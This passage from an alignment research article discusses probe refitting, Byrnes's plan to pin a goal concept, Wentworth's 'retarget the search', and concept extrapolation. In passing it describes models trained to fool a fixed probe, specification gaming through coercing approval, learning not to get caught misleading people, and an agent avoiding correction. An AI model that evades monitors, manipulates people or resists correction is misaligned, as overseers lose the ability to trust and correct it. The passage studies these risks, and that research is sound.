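Refitting the probe, which looks like the simplest remedy if the read-out is allowed to change, may not always keep a concept linearly readable. Fel and colleagues trained a small network on a task that required a certain feature, and repeatedly found and erased the direction that carried it. When they did this at intervals of 20 steps or more, the network kept rebuilding the feature in a form that a linear probe could read. At intervals of 10 steps or fewer, the network came to store the feature only in combination with others. A linear probe could then barely detect the feature, although a nonlinear probe could read it almost perfectly and the network used it as well as before. The language models showed little sign of this. Even after the long runs, nonlinear probes beat linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC.

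Refitting also needs labels that the developer can trust. People can judge harmful answers by reading them, but there may be no such check for a model's hidden beliefs or intentions, and a probe can pass validation while tracking the wrong thing. If a model always tells the truth in the labelled examples, "what is true" and "what the model will say" fit the labels equally well. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a fixed and a refitted probe both scored 1.000 on validation examples of this kind. But refitting did harm on trials where the model was dealing with a rival, with the refitted probe scoring 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

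Libon and colleagues' experiments, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, were also short. Each harmfulness run trained on only 800 answers. The researchers used the benchmarks to check that the models had not got worse, so the runs don't show whether refitted probes would keep tracking the representation while a model learned a great deal.

The improved behaviour was fragile. When Libon and colleagues fine-tuned their safer Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in the model trained against 16 refitted probes. In the standard Llama 3 8B, which had ordinary refusal training, it rose only from 0.11 to 0.12.

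## Pinning a goal concept in an agent that keeps learning

Developers could give an agent a goal by making it want something that it already has a concept for. Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, proposed this in 2023 as a "plan for mediocre alignment". The plan is for reinforcement-learning agents modelled on the human brain, a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. Byrnes said he had no strong reason to think the plan would fail and knew of nothing better, but he did not argue that it would work.

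The agent has a *world model*, which learns how things work and generates thoughts, including possible plans, and a value function, which scores them. Roughly, the score of a thought is a weighted sum over the concepts in it:

$$V = \sum_k w_k c_k .$$

Here $c_k$ measures how strongly the thought involves concept $k$, and $w_k$ measures how much the agent likes that concept. Byrnes compares this to a person who becomes obsessed with the moon because someone they idolise loves it. Once the weight on "moon" is high, moon posters and a career as an astronaut start to appeal to them, although neither has ever rewarded them.

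The plan deliberately raises such a weight for a concept like "human flourishing". The concept is the designated representation, and the value function is the read-out. Developers first let the agent learn from video and text until it has the concept. To find the concept, they might record which activations occur when a character in a video says "human flourishing". They would then have to check what else produces the same pattern, because it might represent somebody saying "human flourishing" rather than the concept itself. Next, they set the concept's weight very high, and perhaps set all the other weights to zero.

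The plan's last step is to limit later changes to the weights while the world model keeps learning. Byrnes reassesses the plan in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) and thinks stopping these changes completely is less realistic than a rule that the chosen desire can never fade and no other desire can become comparably strong.

Some concepts would be harder to locate than others. To find the agent's concept of "I am being sincerely helpful", developers would have to identify moments when the agent is sincerely helpful, but from the outside these look the same as pretending. Byrnes also thinks the chosen concept must be a single learned unit, which rules out long philosophical definitions.

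Byrnes argues that the agent would not deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge any plan to change its beliefs by its present desires. Someone who loves the moon would not be satisfied with a paper circle taped to the ceiling. A harder problem is that an agent with only one desire might fail to recharge its battery unless it worked out each time why that mattered. It would probably have to learn to value useful steps directly, and those acquired desires might eventually compete with the original one.

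### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had made a similar proposal a year earlier in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Developers would find the AI's concept for what they want it to pursue, find its search process, and make that concept the goal of the search. The proposal assumes a version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, that different minds learning about the same world arrive at much the same concepts, so the AI will have a concept for whatever its developers want it to pursue. It also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process, which can take any goal as input and look for ways to achieve it.

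The two proposals differ in where the goal is stored. Byrnes expects programmers to write the value function as a separate component, so they know where to make the edit. Wentworth expects beliefs and goals to emerge together inside one trained network, so developers have to find both.

Another difference is that Byrnes plans to make one edit and then protect it, while Wentworth expects to retarget the search regularly during training, starting when the search is only partly formed. Each time, developers could point the search at the concept's current location, much as they might refit a probe. This deals with drift, but only if they can still recognise the right concept each time. Wentworth doubted that the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, and warned that the target might break down if the AI handled changes in its own theories badly.

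Critics of Wentworth's proposal questioned whether an efficient system's search could be retargeted. The chess program Stockfish, for example, relies on rules of thumb for recognising winning positions, which would help little if its new goal were to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment more than on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. He would also retarget only the outermost search, leaving it free to set its own subgoals. If the critics are right, giving an agent a new goal could make it less capable even before anyone tries to keep the goal fixed. Retargeting is still the last step of Wentworth's strategy in *The Plan* (2025).

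### Updating desires too much or too little

Byrnes's 2025 reassessment starts from the two ways the agent learns. One updates its beliefs, as when a person learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, which changes what they know but not what they want. The other updates its desires from reward, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

The longer the second process runs, the more closely the agent's desires match the reward function, including its mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, the agent can get a high reward by forcing people to approve, for instance by kidnapping their families. This kind of *specification gaming* is the reason to stop or limit updates to desires.

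Byrnes argues that stopping all updates after a fixed time would not be enough, because the agent may learn the wrong lesson first. "Don't get caught misleading people" is probably easier to learn than "don't mislead people", since the reward depends on how people react. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire, so the limits on updates have to be selective.

He suggests that human compassion works this way. On his hypothesis, the brain learns to recognise other people from faces, voices and touch, and updates this recogniser only when someone is present. People therefore don't unlearn compassion for absent friends, even if harming them would go unpunished. He later qualified the argument in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), where he writes that pausing updates produces things like phobias and risk aversion, and that kindness comes from a reward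 that depends on the right thing, such as the belief that others are happy.

Updating desires too little also has dangers. A minor one is that the result depends on the order in which the agent happened to acquire its desires. The major one is *concept extrapolation*, the problem of how to apply a concept in situations where the things usually associated with it no longer occur together. For example, helping an unhappy religious fundamentalist lose their faith fits some connotations of "helpful" but not others. In the severe case, an *ontological crisis*, the agent's account of what exists changes so much that the concept no longer corresponds to anything in that account.

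People faced with such a case think it over and consult their own moral reactions. The agent in Byrnes's plan has no such reactions, and Byrnes doesn't know what it would do. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that start with a weight of zero, and so become indifferent to what it was supposed to want.

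Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because of how they use words like "flourishing". The word partly means "good", so asking whether a strange future counts as flourishing amounts to asking whether it seems good. The concept appears to extend well to new cases because people use their whole capacity for moral judgement to decide whether it applies.

Limiting an agent's desires need not make it much less capable. Byrnes rules out freezing the world model, because an agent has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. An agent with fixed desires can still use everything it learns to make better plans. Some abilities depend on habits, which require desires to update, but he suggests keeping those desires too weak to override the important one.

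This claim rests on argument rather than measurement, and limiting each desire separately might not be enough. Suppose "flourishing" has a weight of 10 and no other concept may exceed 0.5. If 30 desires at that limit all favour the same harmful plan, their combined weight of 15 exceeds the weight of 10 against it.

### What the existing methods could hold in place

Byrnes's plan fixes the read-out but lets the underlying representation keep changing, so ordinary drift alone could break the plan. As in the two-dimensional example, thoughts about flourishing could lose value while unrelated thoughts gain value.

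Freezing everything upstream of the concept would prevent drift, but it would also freeze much of the world model. Developers could instead score plans with a frozen copy of the early network, but the copy could not interpret plans that depended on later discoveries. Somebody would have to describe those plans using concepts the copy already represented, and the agent's own description might be misleading.

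An anchor penalty on the value function's score would let the whole network learn. It would probably hinder learning less than Si and Qin's anchor did, because it would constrain only one number per reference input. But like any anchor, it wouldn't reliably constrain the network on other inputs, and a capable agent will produce plans unlike any of the reference inputs.

The agent also searches for plans with high scores, so rare errors matter much more. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 scores highly without involving any real flourishing. A random set of 1,000 reference plans has less than a 10% chance of including even one such plan. A planner that compares a million plans will meet about 100 of them, and may choose them because they are easier to carry out. When researchers trained language models to lower a fixed probe's score, the models learned to make the probe give wrong readings. A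 planner can exploit a fixed concept in a similar way without any change to the network's weights.

Even a perfect pinning method would only keep the concept responding as it did when the developers chose it. They might no longer want that, depending on how the agent's knowledge grows.

### One concept through three stages of knowledge

Suppose developers give an agent a strong desire for fish to thrive. At that time its world model recognises fish as scaly, finned things that swim. The table shows what the concept "fish" would include if it were frozen then, and what it would include after each of three later changes in the agent's knowledge.

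| | Frozen at the start | Refined | Whales set apart | Grouped by common descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Eel | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Rubber lure | yes | no | no | no |
| Whale | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Cow | no | no | no | yes |

At first the agent only *refines* the concept, learning that eels are fish despite their shape and that rubber lures are not. The frozen representation still excludes eels and includes lures, so the agent might fill the sea with lures, which cost less than salmon. The developers wanted real fish to thrive, so keeping the representation fixed preserves a mistake. Making the edit later would help, but Byrnes's plan requires making it before the agent is able and willing to resist.

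Then the agent learns that whales are mammals, and its concept of fish splits in two. The frozen representation still includes whales. Whether the developers wanted that depends on why they cared about fish. If they wanted to prevent suffering in the sea, whales should stay in, and the frozen concept serves them better than the corrected one. If they wanted healthy fisheries, whales should drop out. The agent can learn from biology that there are two groups, but not which of them its desire was about.

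Without protection, the outcome would depend on how the network stored the two groups. Suppose the value function gives the old "fish" direction a weight of 10. If the new directions for gilled fish and whales are perpendicular to each other and the old direction lies halfway between them, each group gets a value of $10/\sqrt{2}$, or about 7.1. If gilled fish keep the old direction and whales get one perpendicular to it, gilled fish get 10 and whales get 0. If both new directions are perpendicular to the old one, both groups get 0 and the agent stops valuing them. An anchor on the scores of both salmon and whales would keep both at 10 while letting the network use other directions to record that whales are mammals. Developers can therefore prevent an accidental outcome only if they decide in advance which animals should count.

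Finally, the concept *loses its place in a better theory*. Biologists now group animals by common descent, and lungfish are more closely related to cows than to salmon, so the smallest branch of the evolutionary tree that contains every fish also contains cows and people. If the agent transferred its goal to that branch, it would pursue something nobody intended. The frozen representation would still respond to scaly, finned swimmers, which in this case is close to what was wanted, apart from the representation's original mistakes. Cooks and anglers still use the old concept, and anyone who needs to be exact can list the animals it covers.

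A list doesn't help when a concept's meaning depends on a theory the agent has abandoned. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that "manipulation" is such a concept. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, we attribute the action to Bob's will instead of theirs. This treats a person's will as a starting point with no causes. But an agent that can predict people well will see that all their desires have causes, and that its own remarks are among those causes. Honest advice and brainwashing both change what people want, and the agent's better theory may contain no clear distinction between them.

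A frozen representation of "manipulation" would probably still detect cases like the lie about the button. It might not respond to a slow campaign of persuasion that the agent plans with its more accurate model of people. Byrnes compares this to the illusion that the moon follows us as we walk, which doesn't stop anyone from working on lunar trajectories because the calculations never use it. In the same way, the agent's concept of manipulation could survive but have no effect on its plans. This resembles the chat models that kept a direction for harmful requests after they had stopped refusing them.

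The fixed concept of manipulation covers too little, but the better theory contains no obvious replacement. People who become good at influencing others often call this inspiration or leadership, and Byrnes expects that an agent could similarly classify its own manipulation as helpful advice.

### Why a large gain in ability makes this harder

A little more learning would mostly refine an agent's concepts, but a large gain in ability is likely to split or replace many of them, perhaps quickly. People who expect such a change to make earlier safety work fail call it a "sharp left turn". In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes uses the term for the point when AI begins open-ended autonomous learning, in which it works out new ideas and judges for itself whether they make sense.

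The underlying claim is that capabilities generalise further than alignment. An agent can correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but it sees no comparable failure when its desire is attached to an outdated concept. It continues to make good plans, but for something its developers no longer recognise as the goal.

Others argue the opposite, that alignment generalises further. One reason is that recognising a good outcome is often easier than bringing it about, so an agent might judge new situations correctly well before it could create them. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. People who review the agent's discoveries as it makes them can show it how a concept applies to each new case, but an agent that learns autonomously may act on new cases before anyone has reviewed them. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic because he expects powerful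 systems to learn autonomously.

### Concepts that might survive

If vague concepts lose their clear meaning in new situations, developers could look for a precise one. Byrnes considers this approach "not obviously doomed", but knows of no concept that meets his three requirements. The concept would have to stay precise in every future that the agent could bring about, be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and be useful enough to help protect the world from other, dangerous AIs. The first requirement is strict because, to judge a new technology, the agent must evaluate the world that would exist after its introduction, and the natural concepts for describing that world may differ from today's.

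Wentworth replied to Byrnes's essay on manipulation by arguing that a precise concept of manipulation may exist. A general intelligence solves hard problems by dividing them into subproblems. The part working on one subproblem could often do better by taking over resources meant for another, but if that happened constantly, the system could never complete a complicated task. A working general intelligence must therefore have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another, and there may be one natural way to do so. Wentworth admits that the argument doesn't identify the concept.

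Byrnes doubts that minds have separate parts in this sense. He argues that someone drying a sweater for a party still has the party in mind, so they don't shrink the sweater in a hot dryer. Wentworth answered that people do get absorbed in subgoals and forget what they were for. Byrnes agreed, but said people usually notice later and learn from the mistake. Even if Wentworth is right that the parts of a mind need such a rule, the rule would still have to carry over to how an AI treats people, whose goals are much less definite than a subproblem's.

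A different reply is that current language models already judge strange cases well. One commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay argued that much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning rather than instinct, so a model can learn it from text. For example, almost nobody objected to slavery before the eighteenth century, yet many people now feel strongly about moral ideas they first met as arguments. Another commenter guessed that Byrnes's considered judgements about possible futures were closer to those of Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 language model, than to those of most people.

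Byrnes had anticipated part of this: the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a bizarre scenario may be familiar to a model trained on that text. But he says some situations are truly new, as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian. The first commenter replied that people may be no better at such cases, since an Egyptian might condemn us for failing to worship Ra. Byrnes accepted that today's language models are basically fine, which he thinks is mainly because they imitate human writing. He expects that influence to weaken as reinforcement learning plays a larger part, and to disappear in the brain-like systems he has in mind.

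A language model's good answers are weak evidence that a goal pinned to one of its internal concepts would generalise equally well. The model can draw on everything it knows when it reasons about an unusual case, whereas a fixed read-out depends on one direction. Lampinen and colleagues found that such a direction can work on ordinary questions and reverse on unusual ones.

### Where the proposal stands

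Byrnes has become more pessimistic about his plan. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he lists its conflict with continuous learning and concept extrapolation among his main concerns. He also says he is unsure whether he still agrees with everything in the reassessment. He now puts more effort into designing reward functions inspired by human social instincts.

That approach has the same problem. One version would use interpretability tools to find the agent's concepts of human emotions and connect them to its reward, but those concepts would also change as the agent learns. In the 2026 notes, Byrnes describes a general dilemma between continuing to update the agent's desires and stopping.

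Both options seem unacceptable to him at first glance, but he leans toward continuing to update, partly because people already live this way. He would also have the agent study the risks of advanced AI and discuss them with people before it uses any radical technology. This would postpone only some of the difficulty, because philosophical reasoning alone can overturn a concept.

Byrnes would also rely on the agent to protect the values it cares about, much as he avoids cigarettes so that he never comes to want them. This would let the agent choose what stays fixed, and it helps only if the agent's values are already good. An agent with bad values could use the same foresight to avoid correction.

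None of these arguments has been tested on the kind of agent they concern, because it does not exist. There also appears to be no published experiment that follows a protected goal concept through a large capability gain in any other system. Researchers could run a modest version with a language model by choosing a concept at an early checkpoint, writing down how it should apply to cases the model does not yet understand, and holding its read-out fixed on reference inputs while pretraining continues. If the read-out failed on the original cases, the cause would be drift. If it failed only on the new cases, the method would have preserved the concept, but the read-out would have failed to extrapolate.
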